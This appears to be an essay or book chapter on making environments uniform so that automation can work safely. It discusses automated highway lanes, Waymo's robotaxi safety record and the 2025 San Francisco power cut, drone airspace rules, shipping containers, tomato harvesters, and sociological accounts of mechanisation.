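Even a good design would have faced a deadlock. Suppose a freeway has four lanes in one direction, each able to carry 2,200 cars an hour, and 8,800 cars arrive an hour. The authority reserves one lane for automated cars. If 5 per cent of cars are automated, 440 use the reserved lane, and the other 8,360 must use three lanes that can carry only 6,600.

Converting one of four lanes for equipped cars makes traffic worse until a quarter of cars have the equipment. Until then, most drivers wait in a longer queue beside a half-empty lane, and they have little reason to buy the equipment while so few roads support it. If the converted lane can carry 5,500 cars an hour, about 45 per cent of cars would need the equipment to fill all four lanes.

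Building an extra lane avoids the longer queue but costs far more. Widening and similar projects averaged more than $1 million a mile in the early 1990s, and rebuilding one interchange in a large city could cost tens of millions.

Researchers at PATH recognized the problem early. *AHS Deployment* (Hall and Tsao, 1994) assessed the technical and institutional uncertainties before the consortium began its work. *Constraints on Initial AHS Deployment* (Tsao, 1994) argued that equipped cars, modified roads, carmakers' commitment, insurance and public acceptance would all have to grow gradually, and proposed starting with a shuttle van service on freeways. This would ease the deadlock because one operator could buy all the vans and negotiate for the lane. Vans would also make better use of a nearly empty lane, since 220 vans with ten passengers each carry as many people as 2,200 cars with only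 a driver.

### Cars that use the roads as they are

*Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration* (Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau, 1997) describes a rival approach also shown at the San Diego demonstration, in which vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University followed the road by computer vision and could mix with human drivers. The consortium's analysis suggested that automated cars in mixed traffic would do little to improve capacity or safety. Highway officials still liked the idea because it needed hardly any new construction.

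Robotaxi companies have since built their business on this approach. A single robotaxi can earn fares on its first day, whether or not anyone else owns one, so there is no deadlock. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa together in early September 2026. It could hardly have expanded to all three at once if a road authority had needed to rebuild their streets first.

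By that month Waymo was providing more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000. The 20,000-car target comes from unnamed people familiar with the company's plans.

Waymo chooses which streets to use instead of changing them. In a new city, its staff first drive the cars manually to map the streets, and then specialists test the system. The service accepts trips only inside a fixed area, which is part of its operational design domain. Bloomberg's estimates of these areas, reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026), range from about 130 square kilometres in Houston and Dallas to about 900 in Phoenix. The company can also suspend the service, for instance in a storm. Limiting the service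 in these ways is Kirsh's "Just Say No" strategy.

Waymo can decline trips outside its mapped area, but it can't control everything that enters the streets inside it, such as a child running into the road. So the evidence for its safety is a crash record, whereas the automated highway might in principle have allowed a proof of safety for a closed lane.

### What the crash record supports

Waymo's data cover 271.3 million miles without a driver in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95 per cent rarer.

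Over the whole distance, these rates imply about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,020 for human drivers. Nearly half of the difference comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, which an automated freeway lane would not have prevented. Waymo had 15 of these collisions, and human drivers would have had about 404.

These quarterly figures come from Waymo itself and have not been peer reviewed, and the comparison with human drivers depends on how the company estimated the human crash rate from police data. Waymo can also choose its driving conditions. If it stays off the road in storms while the human figure includes them, the comparison favors Waymo. But this could hardly explain the whole gap. Even if a tenth of human driving took place in conditions that Waymo avoids, the human crash rate in those conditions would have to be about 47 times as high as in other conditions to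 account for the difference.

The record is weaker evidence about deaths alone. Even at the mid-1990s US rate of 1.7 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect fewer than five deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. The data also come from only five of its 15 cities, so they are good evidence for the streets and weather where the cars have driven most, but weaker evidence for the newer cities.

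Still, if the figures are roughly right, the consortium underestimated the safety of automated cars in mixed traffic, at least on city streets. Its doubts about capacity have proved more accurate, since a robotaxi among human drivers takes up about as much road as any other car.

### When the traffic lights went out

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights and parts of the mobile phone network failed. The Business Journal (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights blinking, and of others stopped in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and returned its cars to the road on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

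Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, those that have lost power. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation that they are making the safest choice. Waymo said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, presumably counting each crossing, and promised a software update.

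An arrangement like this can work well when one signal is broken but fail when a thousand are. In a hypothetical example, 800 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes, and 20 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars request help at 5 per cent of crossings, 20 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If the cars' software is less certain and requests help at 15 per cent, 60 arrive each minute, and the backlog at first grows by 20 cars a minute. Losing the phone network makes the delays worse because some requests never arrive.

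The probability of such a failure is also hard to estimate from a crash record. Crashes mostly happen one at a time, so a company can estimate their rate from millions of ordinary miles. But a power cut affects every car in the city at once, and a company may see only a few power cuts in years of driving.

Stopping is usually the right response for a single confused car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles during an earthquake, flood or fire. Injury statistics would probably miss this harm, because the victim may be waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

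The power cut also showed that "self-contained" cars depend on traffic signals owned by a public authority and phone masts owned by telephone companies, neither of which had promised Waymo that the equipment would work. An automated highway would have needed backup power for any roadside radios and computers that coordinated the traffic, although the magnets in the San Diego road needed no electricity.

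### Should pedestrians adapt?

Changing how people behave is cheaper than changing the road. In 2018 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, suggested in an interview that pedestrians should do some of the adapting. The Los Angeles Times (2018) explained that software is more likely to identify people who use crosswalks, because the markings and lights help it recognize them. Ng had earlier written an essay for *Wired* about changing roads and attitudes. According to the blog post *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, the press interpreted the essay as a stronger demand for new roads than it was.

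Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, objected to Ng's suggestion in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, though he agreed with the article that had quoted Ng that self-driving cars were further off than many people thought. His reasons draw on an earlier essay, *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*. There he writes that on a dark country road he would climb into the bushes to let a car pass, because he can't tell whether the driver has seen him. In a city, pedestrians and drivers constantly signal to each other, which lets pedestrians claim their share of the street. Brooks fears that if self-driving cars can't exchange these signals, people in cities may end up giving way as they do on the country road.

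The psychologist Gary Marcus accused Ng of "redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". He told the Los Angeles Times that if safety required separating cars completely from human drivers and pedestrians, the technology already existed: trains. This is a fair objection to full separation, but cars on the automated highway, unlike trains, could leave the special lane and take people to their own doors.

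Ng's proposal is a house rule, like the one that told the child to stay out of the kitchen, but later figures are evidence against needing it. Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have in the same areas, without having barred people from crossing where they like. Brooks's worry about who gives way is harder to settle, since pedestrians might be safer partly because they have become more wary of driverless cars. Researchers would have to watch people crossing the street and measure how long they wait. Human drivers are also an imperfect standard. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes a pedestrian who wants to cross behind a car, and a driver who brakes and insists on waving him across in front, so that both lose time.

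### Where a special road still makes sense

When its funding was in doubt, the consortium proposed smaller projects, such as buses that steer themselves around a maintenance yard, automated forklifts for containers, and convoys of trucks that follow a lead truck with a driver. It also suggested snowploughs that use markers under the snow to find the edge of the road. Airports were already using driverless shuttles on fixed guideways. In most of these cases, one organisation can own the vehicles and control the route, so it can equip both together. Many of the vehicles also move slowly or have a trained driver on board.

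A busy freight route between a port and a depot could qualify for the same reasons. The owner would need enough trucks to fill the lane, or permission to reserve it only at night, when other drivers need it least. The case for building such lanes more widely would be stronger if measurements that included trucks and working exits showed a gain in capacity, or if robotaxi crashes rose sharply as the service spread to places with more snow or faster roads.

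Robotaxis alone are a poor reason to reserve a lane. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has about 1,200 cars in San Francisco, its largest fleet. If they all passed the same point within one hour, they would use just over half of an ordinary lane's capacity. TxDOT doesn't expect automated cars to make up a substantial share of traffic until after 2050. If that forecast is right, most lanes reserved in the next decade would carry fewer people than they do now, unless buses or trucks filled them.

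Cities can make smaller changes without choosing between the two approaches. Backup batteries at major traffic lights would have kept some of San Francisco's intersections working in December 2025. They would have helped human drivers too, so the money would be well spent even if robotaxi companies later left the city.

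## Can drones be kept apart from other aircraft?

In open country, private pilots avoid other aircraft mainly by looking out of the window, a practice called *see and avoid*. Controllers may warn them about traffic, but the pilots still have to keep looking. *Annex C*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes this lookout as the layer on which airspace safety is based. A drone has nobody on board to keep a lookout.

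One substitute is a person on the ground who watches the drone and the sky around it. US rules already require this for most commercial drones. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight, unless the operator has an individual waiver. Inspecting 50 km of pipeline this way takes many observers. Flights *beyond visual line of sight*, where nobody watches the drone directly, need some other way to avoid crewed aircraft.

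### Reserving a block of air

Regulators first turned to segregation, which gives the drone a block of airspace and keeps everyone else out. Britain has several kinds of block. A *danger area* is airspace where something hazardous may happen at stated times, and a temporary one typically lasts six months. In a *temporary segregated area*, one user has the airspace to itself. Other aircraft may enter a *temporary reserved area* under agreed rules, for instance if they carry certain equipment.

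A new block has to go through the CAA's airspace change process. The authorities then publish it in the official guide to the country's airspace, which pilots consult when planning a flight. There are also bulletins called NOTAMs for short-lived hazards.

Other pilots must fly around a block of airspace reserved for a drone. Suppose an operator reserves a block 20 km long and 4 km wide for eight hours a day, but its drone flies for only two. Pilots then avoid an empty block for the other six hours. One such block is a nuisance, but hundreds would close off much of the lower sky. The CAA does not consider segregation scalable and wants drones to eventually share airspace with crewed aircraft.

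Landing the drone before a crewed aircraft enters the airspace is less wasteful. This works like the interlocked gate of a robot cell, which puts the robot in a safe state when someone opens it. For the drone, the safe state is being on the ground. This requires either equipment that detects approaching aircraft or a rule that pilots call before they enter.

A block of airspace is harder to police than a factory gate. In uncontrolled airspace, an aircraft may carry neither a radio nor a transponder (a device that answers radar with the aircraft's identity and height), so it may stray into the block unnoticed. Drones also stray into airspace where they are not allowed. In September 2017 a hobby drone hit a US Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The drone's pilot did not know that a temporary flight restriction covered the area, and he had sent the drone about two and a half miles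 away, too far to see it. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade.

### Grading the risk of a collision

Most drone flights don't justify closing a block of airspace, so regulators need a way to judge how much protection each one requires. Many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024) deals with collisions in three steps.

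The operator first finds the *initial air risk class*, from ARC-a to ARC-d, which reflects how often a drone would typically meet a crewed aircraft in that kind of airspace. The class depends on height, whether controllers manage the traffic, and whether an airport or town is nearby.

The operator may then lower the class by choosing the place and time of the flight. A remote valley may have much less traffic than the general category implies, and fewer private pilots fly at night. The CAA expects the operator to support such a claim with data on local traffic.

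Whatever risk remains determines how well the drone must *detect and avoid* other aircraft, which is the technical replacement for see and avoid.

| Remaining class | Meetings with crewed aircraft | Duty to detect and avoid |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | Extremely rare | None |
| ARC-b | Rare, but not negligible | Low, with simple equipment and simple manoeuvres |
| ARC-c | Moderately likely | Medium, with equipment of the kind that crewed aviation uses |
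| ARC-d | Frequent | High, with systems that meet recognised standards if such flights are routine |

The higher classes on this scale are partly theoretical. *Technical and operational mitigations for air risks* explains that Finland's regulator, Traficom, does not accept operations above ARC-b because of the risk that remains with current drones and operations.

For ARC-b flights below 500 feet (152 m), JARUS expects the drone to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft never operate. A drone descending from 120 metres to 15 metres at 5 metres per second takes 21 seconds. If an observer needs another 15 seconds to confirm the danger and alert the pilot, an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second (over 200 km/h) covers 2.2 km in that time, so the observer must spot it at least that far away. As with a light curtain, the required distance is the approach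 speed multiplied by the response time. Spotting an aircraft at 2.2 km is feasible on a clear day, since JARUS assumes that people can see traffic up to about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) away. A camera that recognises aircraft only within 1 km would give the drone just 17 seconds, less than the descent takes.

### One power line, two flights

Suppose a company wants to inspect a power line in the British countryside, using a drone one metre across. Fewer than 50 people live in each square kilometre, which puts the flight in ground risk class 3 on JARUS's scale. The drone could fly along the line close to the wires, or photograph them from open air 100 metres above the ground.

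The CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* gives the higher flight an initial air risk class of ARC-c. Flying lower in the open would not help, because crewed aircraft may be in this airspace without anyone else knowing and may descend below 500 feet without warning.

Within 50 feet (15 m) of the line, the drone is in an *atypical air environment*, often called shielded airspace, and the class can be ARC-a. The CAA's other examples include the air within 100 feet of a building and the air up to 50 feet above private property such as an industrial site.

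SORA combines air and ground risk into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, which determines how much evidence of safety the operator must supply.

| | Close to the line | In the open | In the open, reduced to ARC-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air risk class | ARC-a | ARC-c | ARC-b |
| SAIL | II | IV | II |
| Detect and avoid | Not required | Required, and in routine use | Required, with at least one further safeguard |

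The difference between levels II and IV can be expensive. Under the European Union's version of the method, *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), an operator at level IV should use a drone whose design has been verified by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. But shielding doesn't always lower the level. Over a crowded area with ground risk class 6, all three flights would be at level V, because the danger to people below determines the level. The flight close to the line would still not need detect-and-avoid equipment.

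### Why shielded airspace is not empty

In one respect, a power line separates drones from other aircraft more reliably than a published boundary does, because pilots avoid wires for their own safety even if they have never read a notice about the drone. The operator also doesn't have to close any airspace or build anything.

Some pilots, however, have reasons to fly there. The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in an Atypical Air Environment* (2025) concludes that nobody in Britain can guarantee that such airspace is free of crewed aircraft. Military and emergency aircraft use it, and so do infrastructure owners such as National Grid, which runs the electricity network. A power company can keep its own helicopter away from its own drone, but it can't predict where an air ambulance will need to fly.

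The CAA therefore usually asks operators to do more than keep the drone close to the wires. By default, the operator publishes a NOTAM, and the drone carries a bright anti-collision light and a radio that transmits its position and receives the positions of other aircraft. The drone also needs a reliable means of containment, such as a *geo-cage* (software that keeps it inside a set volume).

"Improbable" also describes the risk on one flight, while a regulator has to consider all flights together. In an invented example, drones meet a crewed aircraft once in 10,000 hours close to power lines and once in 100 hours in the open. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would have ten meetings if it stayed near the lines and 1,000 if it flew in the open. Detect-and-avoid equipment that handled 99 per cent of the meetings in the open would also leave ten unresolved. On these figures, flying near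 the lines without the equipment would be about as safe as flying in the open with it. But if the fleet grew tenfold, there would be 100 meetings a year near the lines, and the operators might need the equipment there too. The CAA bases its policy on present traffic and expects to review it.

The shielded zone also leaves little room to fly. According to the CAA's *Operating within an Atypical Air Environment (AAE)* (2026), the whole operation, including the buffers for emergencies, has to fit inside it. If a gust pushes a drone towards the edge at 5 metres per second, and the drone reacts after half a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, it travels 7.5 metres before it stops. With a position error of 2 metres, the buffer takes up 9.5 of the zone's 15 metres. At 10 metres per second, the buffer would be 27 metres, so the drone could not stay within the zone.

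The same guide requires that the drone's fail-safe logic not take it out of the zone. This rules out a common response to a lost radio link, climbing and flying straight home. Climbing keeps the drone clear of trees and wires but takes it into the open air where other aircraft fly.

### Making every aircraft visible

To share airspace more widely, drones must be able to locate crewed aircraft. The main technology for this is ADS-B, in which an aircraft determines its position by satellite and broadcasts it. In 2022 the British government and the CAA recommended that crewed aircraft use ADS-B on one frequency and drones use it on another. Cheaper portable devices also exist, but the pilot's body, the aircraft's materials or a hill can weaken their signal. Some aircraft use other systems, and a receiver built for one system may not detect the rest. A crewed aircraft may therefore be nearby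 even when the drone receives no signal from it.

A regulator can close this gap by creating a *transponder mandatory zone*, where aircraft must normally carry a working transponder. The drone then no longer has to handle traffic that gives no signal. A pilot can still break the rule unknowingly if their transponder fails and they don't notice.

Traffic management services could do more, such as checking before take-off that planned routes don't conflict and raising an alarm when a drone leaves its route. The CAA is still developing its policy on these services, and in the meantime it uses temporary reserved areas to try out mixed traffic. The EU's counterpart is called *U-space*, and EASA accepts some of its services as ways to lower collision risk. EU rules also require crewed aircraft to make themselves electronically visible in U-space airspace that controllers don't manage.

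All this works best when everyone takes part, but the benefits and costs fall on different people. A mine can put a transmitter on every water cart because it owns the carts as well as the trucks, but a drone company can't do the same for the gliders and old aeroplanes in its way, which belong to other people.

### Who should give way?

In the United States, whether drones can be kept apart from other aircraft became the main dispute over *Part 108*, a proposed rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, drones would fly no higher than 400 feet (122 m) and take off from sites with controlled access and approved boundaries. Those access controls would cover only the launch site, so other aircraft could still use the airspace above it.

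The proposal would also reverse a basic rule of the air. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* explains that a crewed aircraft would sometimes have to give way to a drone if it doesn't broadcast its position. The crewed aircraft would not have to do so near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas.

The first comment period drew roughly 3,100 submissions, according to AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the comments dealt with right of way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reopened comments on the subject for two weeks in January 2026 and asked, among other things, about portable devices and anonymity for pilots who use them.

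The change would help drone operators, because drones can much more easily avoid aircraft that transmit their position. Operators also want a decision soon. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Keller Cliffton, who runs the delivery company Zipline, argued that uncertainty about the rules is the fastest way to freeze private investment.

Private pilots would have to buy equipment or give way to something they can hardly see. A pilot flying at 60 metres per second who spots a small drone 500 metres ahead would reach it in about eight seconds. Spotting drones is especially hard for agricultural pilots, who spray crops a few metres above the ground while watching for wires and the edge of the field. Some pilots also distrust the equipment. A reader commenting on AVweb's report complained that someone the FAA accuses of breaking its ADS-B rules has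 no real defence.

The pilots have the better argument on safety. A right-of-way rule prevents a collision only if the party that must yield can detect the other in time, and this rule would place that duty on pilots who often can't. In practice, it would mainly push them to buy transmitters. If a portable transmitter cost $500 and 200 aircraft in a county had none, equipping them all would cost $100,000. A drone company that wanted to serve the county might find it worthwhile to pay for them.

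The rule missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by an executive order. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to the dispute over right of way, but a senior Transportation Department official said the department did not want to lock itself into one technology. FedScoop also mentions a long government shutdown. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent its final text to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public. The FAA legally has until 7 December 2026 to issue the rule. The Transportation Department official said that the published proposal is "very much what's coming", so the right-of-way change may well survive. AVweb adds that a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

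### An aircraft cannot simply stop

A robot arm or a metro train can make itself safe by stopping, but a drone can't, because even one that can hover is still in the way of other aircraft. It has to land to be safe, and descending puts the people below at risk.

SORA therefore also has the operator consider the area outside the drone's planned volume, out to the distance a runaway drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, or 5 km if that is farther. For a drone with a top speed of 75 metres per second, the distance is 13.5 km. If there are towns or crowds in this area, the drone may need stronger containment. In the UK version, basic containment is generally enough to protect neighbouring airspace, provided the flight ends immediately once the drone leaves its volume, which means bringing it down wherever it is.

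A geo-cage acts only on the drone, so it doesn't keep crewed aircraft out of the block. An aeroplane flying at 60 metres per second will travel 1.1 km into the block even if its pilot notices the mistake exactly at the boundary and turns at the usual three degrees per second. Buffers that wide on both sides of the 4 km wide block would leave the drone a strip 1.8 km wide, and would still not protect it from a pilot who never learns that the block is there.

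## What must be standardised before machines can do the work?

Drones could avoid other aircraft more easily if every aircraft carried the same kind of transmitter. Many industries have needed similar uniformity before machines could take over a job. In shipping, for example, companies argued for years over what size containers should be.

When the cargo ship *Warrior* sailed from Brooklyn to Bremerhaven in 1954, it carried 194,582 bags, barrels, crates and cartons. Marc Levinson's *The Box That Shrank the World* describes how dockworkers moved each item into a warehouse, lowered it into the hold and positioned it so it would not shift in heavy seas. Mechanising this would have been very hard because the items differed in shape and weight and needed different places in the hold.

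In April 1956 Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, shipped 58 truck bodies without their wheels from Newark to Houston. His accountants put the cost of loading at 15.8 cents a ton, 97 per cent less than the $5.83 on an ordinary ship. Loading and unloading made up a little over a third of the cost of a voyage by the *Warrior*, a conventional cargo ship, so eliminating nearly all of that expense would have cut the total by about a third.

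Ships also spent less time in port. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) reports that before containers, ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time there. If containers cut that time by three-quarters, the same ship could make twice as many voyages.

Railways and shipping lines had used metal containers since the 1920s without saving money. A dockworker had to climb onto each container to attach hooks, and the containers then sat among barrels and bales. The large savings came when cranes, ships and trucks all fitted the container. The first purpose-built container crane, which began work in 1959, could load an 18-tonne container every three minutes, more than 40 times the average rate of a gang of dockworkers.

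### Agreeing on a box

Other companies soon ordered containers to suit their own business. McLean's company had started with boxes 33 feet long, while Matson, which sailed between California and Hawaii, used 24-foot boxes, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018). Some owners preferred their containers to be incompatible with others. The New York Central Railroad could use its own containers to stop customers from sending freight by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad.

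If ten shipping lines use incompatible boxes and all call at the same ten ports, they need 100 sets of cranes. With one standard box, ten sets might be enough.

American companies began discussing a container standard in 1958 at the urging of the US Navy, which feared having to supply troops with incompatible ships and containers (Levinson, 2017, *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*). Engineers argued about the thickness of the end walls, which mattered to railways but not to shipping lines. Several lines also wanted their own corner fittings to become the standard. McLean finally let everyone use his company's patents on the fittings for free.

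The standard shipping container was eight feet (2.4 metres) wide and 20 or 40 feet (6.1 or 12.2 metres) long, with a steel fitting at each corner. A crane lowers a frame with four locks, which enter holes in the top fittings and turn to grip the box. The same fittings attach the box to a truck or to another box. The crane can therefore handle wine and televisions in the same way, provided the box isn't too heavy. Standard pods in a chip factory similarly let one transport system serve many different machines.

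Bernhofen and colleagues date international standardisation to 1965, while the museum dates the end of the bargaining to 1966. According to a passage from Levinson's book quoted in Danny Yee's Book Reviews, the International Organization for Standardization was preparing its first full draft in 1970. The dates probably differ because the negotiators settled different parts at different times. Containerships first crossed the Atlantic in 1966, before the full draft was ready, and within three years they carried almost all trade across the North Atlantic.

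### How much trade the container created

Bernhofen and colleagues estimated the effect of containers on trade among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They first dated adoption by the year each country began handling containers. On this measure, trade between two industrialised countries was about 1,240 per cent higher 15 years after both had adopted containers. Containers alone can hardly explain this, since world trade grew only about sevenfold from the early 1960s to 1990. Countries that expected their trade to grow also had more reason to build container ports. Bernhofen and colleagues warn that differences in the timing of adoption are not convincing evidence of cause.

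They then compared goods that fit into containers with goods that don't, on routes where both countries had adopted the technology. Between industrialised countries, trade in the goods that fit grew 17.4 per cent more than trade in the others. For the world as a whole, the difference was 14.1 per cent and took 10 to 15 years to appear. This comparison is more convincing, but it misses any benefit that reached all goods, such as less crowded ports, so the total effect could be well above 17 per cent.

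The benefits also depended on location. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) reports that US counties near container ports grew by an additional 70 per cent from 1950 to 2010. Because containerships need deep water, the study used the depth of ports before containerisation to separate the effect of containers from other causes of growth. Meanwhile, old ports with narrow streets and short piers lost trade.

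### A tomato bred for a machine

Breeders can standardise tomatoes by changing the plant, even though farmers can't set the fruit's dimensions by agreement. A person picking tomatoes can choose the ripe ones and return later for the rest. A harvester that takes the whole plant gets only one chance, so most of the fruit has to be ripe at the same time. Suppose pickers visit a field five times and find a fifth of the crop ripe on each visit. A machine would collect only a fifth of the crop in good condition. If breeding makes 85 per cent of the fruit ripen together, the farmer loses 15 per cent, which may be worth it if labour is expensive.

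Jack Hanna, a plant scientist at the University of California, Davis, recognised this need in 1942 and wanted tomatoes that ripened uniformly and could withstand a machine. According to ASABE, an American society of agricultural engineers, he and the engineer Coby Lorenzen began developing a harvester in 1949. After many failures, they had a working machine in 1959. UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters* explains that people called the new fruit the "square tomato" because its blocky shape kept it from rolling off the harvester.

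Breeding had made the tomato harvesting machine possible, but growers had little reason to buy it while labour was cheap. By 1963 they had a reason, because they expected to lose 80 per cent of their cheap pickers when the Bracero programme, which brought in workers from Mexico, ended. Between 1963 and 1968, the US harvest of tomatoes for sauce, ketchup and similar products went from almost entirely manual to mostly mechanical, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*.

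### Actions that people repeat in the same way

In *The Shape of Actions* (1999), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch give a more general account of what machines can take over. They distinguish *mimeomorphic* actions, which people are content to perform in the same way in similar situations (such as swinging a golf club), from *polimorphic* actions, which people expect to vary with the social context (such as writing a love letter). They argue that machines can't act, but can reproduce the behaviour in mimeomorphic actions.

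Cash machines, for example, took over part of the bank clerk's job once customers accepted a more uniform way of asking for money. A clerk could understand a customer who said, "I need enough for the weekend," but with an ordinary cash machine the customer had to enter a code and choose an amount.

*Ways of Going On*, an analysis of medical skill that uses the same distinction, points out that some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated to mechanise, so willingness is not enough. Stowing a barrel so that it won't roll is arguably one of these, or was in 1954, because the difficulty is physical and has little to do with social custom. The container removed that difficulty, whereas the cash machine avoided the need to interpret what the customer meant.

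The claim that machines can't imitate polimorphic actions looks too strong, at least for the finished text, because language models now write passable love letters. But a designer who wants to prove something about a machine still benefits when people use it uniformly, because the world model then has fewer cases to cover.

### How Pasteur's vaccine reached the farm

Sometimes a technique works outside the laboratory only because people reproduce some of the conditions in which it was developed. The sociologist Bruno Latour (1999), in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, argues that this happened with Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine. In the 1870s, vets linked anthrax outbreaks to soil, wind, weather and farming methods, because the disease struck without a clear pattern. Pasteur and his assistants worked on a farm, learned from the vets, and took the anthrax bacterium back to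 their laboratory in Paris. There they could grow it without competing microbes and weaken it. Animals given the weakened form then resisted the strong one.

In 1881 Pasteur tested the vaccine in public at a farm in Pouilly-le-Fort. He predicted that the vaccinated animals would live and the untreated ones would die, and they did. Latour says the trial succeeded because the farm had first become more like the laboratory. He compares scientific facts to trains, which "do not work off their rails". After the trial, the vaccine could work across France if farmers and vets followed a limited set of laboratory practices: disinfection, cleanliness, proper storage, the right injection technique, timing and record-keeping.

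Pasteur had to negotiate how much of the farm to change, because the vaccine would fail if he asked for too little and farmers would refuse if he asked for too much. He did not need to remove the mud or the other animals. Designers face a similar choice when they look for a weak assumption about the environment that still gives a safety guarantee.

Latour's evidence has a weakness. When the vaccine failed elsewhere, notably in Italy, Pasteur checked whether people had followed his instructions. Such a check can reveal a mistake, but it can also shield a faulty product from blame, since someone has nearly always departed from the instructions in some way. A fair test has to specify the necessary conditions beforehand. *Levers and Counterweights* (1991) also challenges Latour's wider claim that laboratories are irreplaceable sources of political strength. Its example is an Australian laboratory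 for foreign animal diseases that, in the subtitle's words, "failed to raise the world".

### What the foresters removed

The political scientist James Scott warns in *Seeing Like a State* that people who simplify a place may remove something it needs. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often spruce, so officials could count the trees and predict the timber yield. The first planting usually grew well, partly because the old forest had left rich soil, but later plantings often did worse. The foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood, which had helped support the soil and the forest's insects and birds. Villagers lost firewood, grazing and medicinal plants that had never appeared in the timber accounts.

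Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) notes that Scott also documents the ecological destruction that followed when these methods reached Southeast Asia. It interprets his argument as a criticism of authoritarian planning, not of science. On this reading, planners should pay attention to local knowledge, distrust sweeping experiments, and let the people affected help with the design.

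The argument applies only weakly to a new robot cell. Engineers build the cell from parts they chose, so they have no long-established soil to damage, as a forester does. If a clamp is in the wrong place, they usually find out within days, whereas a forester may not discover a mistake until the second crop, decades later. The factory also bears much of the loss from its own mistakes.

The risk of losing unwritten knowledge is greater where engineers automate a workplace that already runs well. A mine that removes truck drivers also loses people who might notice a slippery road. A maintenance technician may know that a sensor misreads when a part shifts by a few millimetres, though no drawing mentions it. Designers can ask these workers about the undocumented parts of their jobs, and run the old and new arrangements side by side for a while. This won't uncover everything, because skilled workers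 may not notice all that they do.

### Who pays for the change

The owner of a robot cell pays for the fence and keeps the extra output. With containers, shipping lines paid most of the early costs, because ports such as New York and London were reluctant to invest in an uncertain technology. Later, ports had to spend heavily to keep their trade. Levinson (2006) reports in *Thinking Out of the Box*, an excerpt from his book, that Antwerp spent $4 billion on port expansion between 1987 and 1997, including expropriating 2,000 hectares of land.

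Standardised cargo handling put dockworkers out of work. In the early 1950s, New York and London each had more than 50,000 registered dockworkers. After repeated strikes, American unions won payments for displaced workers in the early 1960s. These unions could stop a ship from sailing, which gave them bargaining power that most people affected by a new standard lack.

Places far from a good port also fell behind. Levinson cites a study in which shipping a container from Baltimore to Durban, South Africa, cost $2,500, while moving it another 215 miles (346 km) by road to Maseru, in landlocked Lesotho, cost $7,500 more. The road trip made up three-quarters of the total, so a cheaper sea voyage does little for a shipper in Maseru.

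Tomato harvesters were expensive, so they suited large farms. According to FERN, a US news organisation that covers food and farming, they soon displaced 80 per cent of California's tomato growers, along with farm workers. Activists sued the University of California for abusing research programmes meant to help small farmers, but lost. FERN also mentions an account that the machine kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. Larger harvests may also have created jobs in transport and processing, though not necessarily for the farmers who had to sell up.

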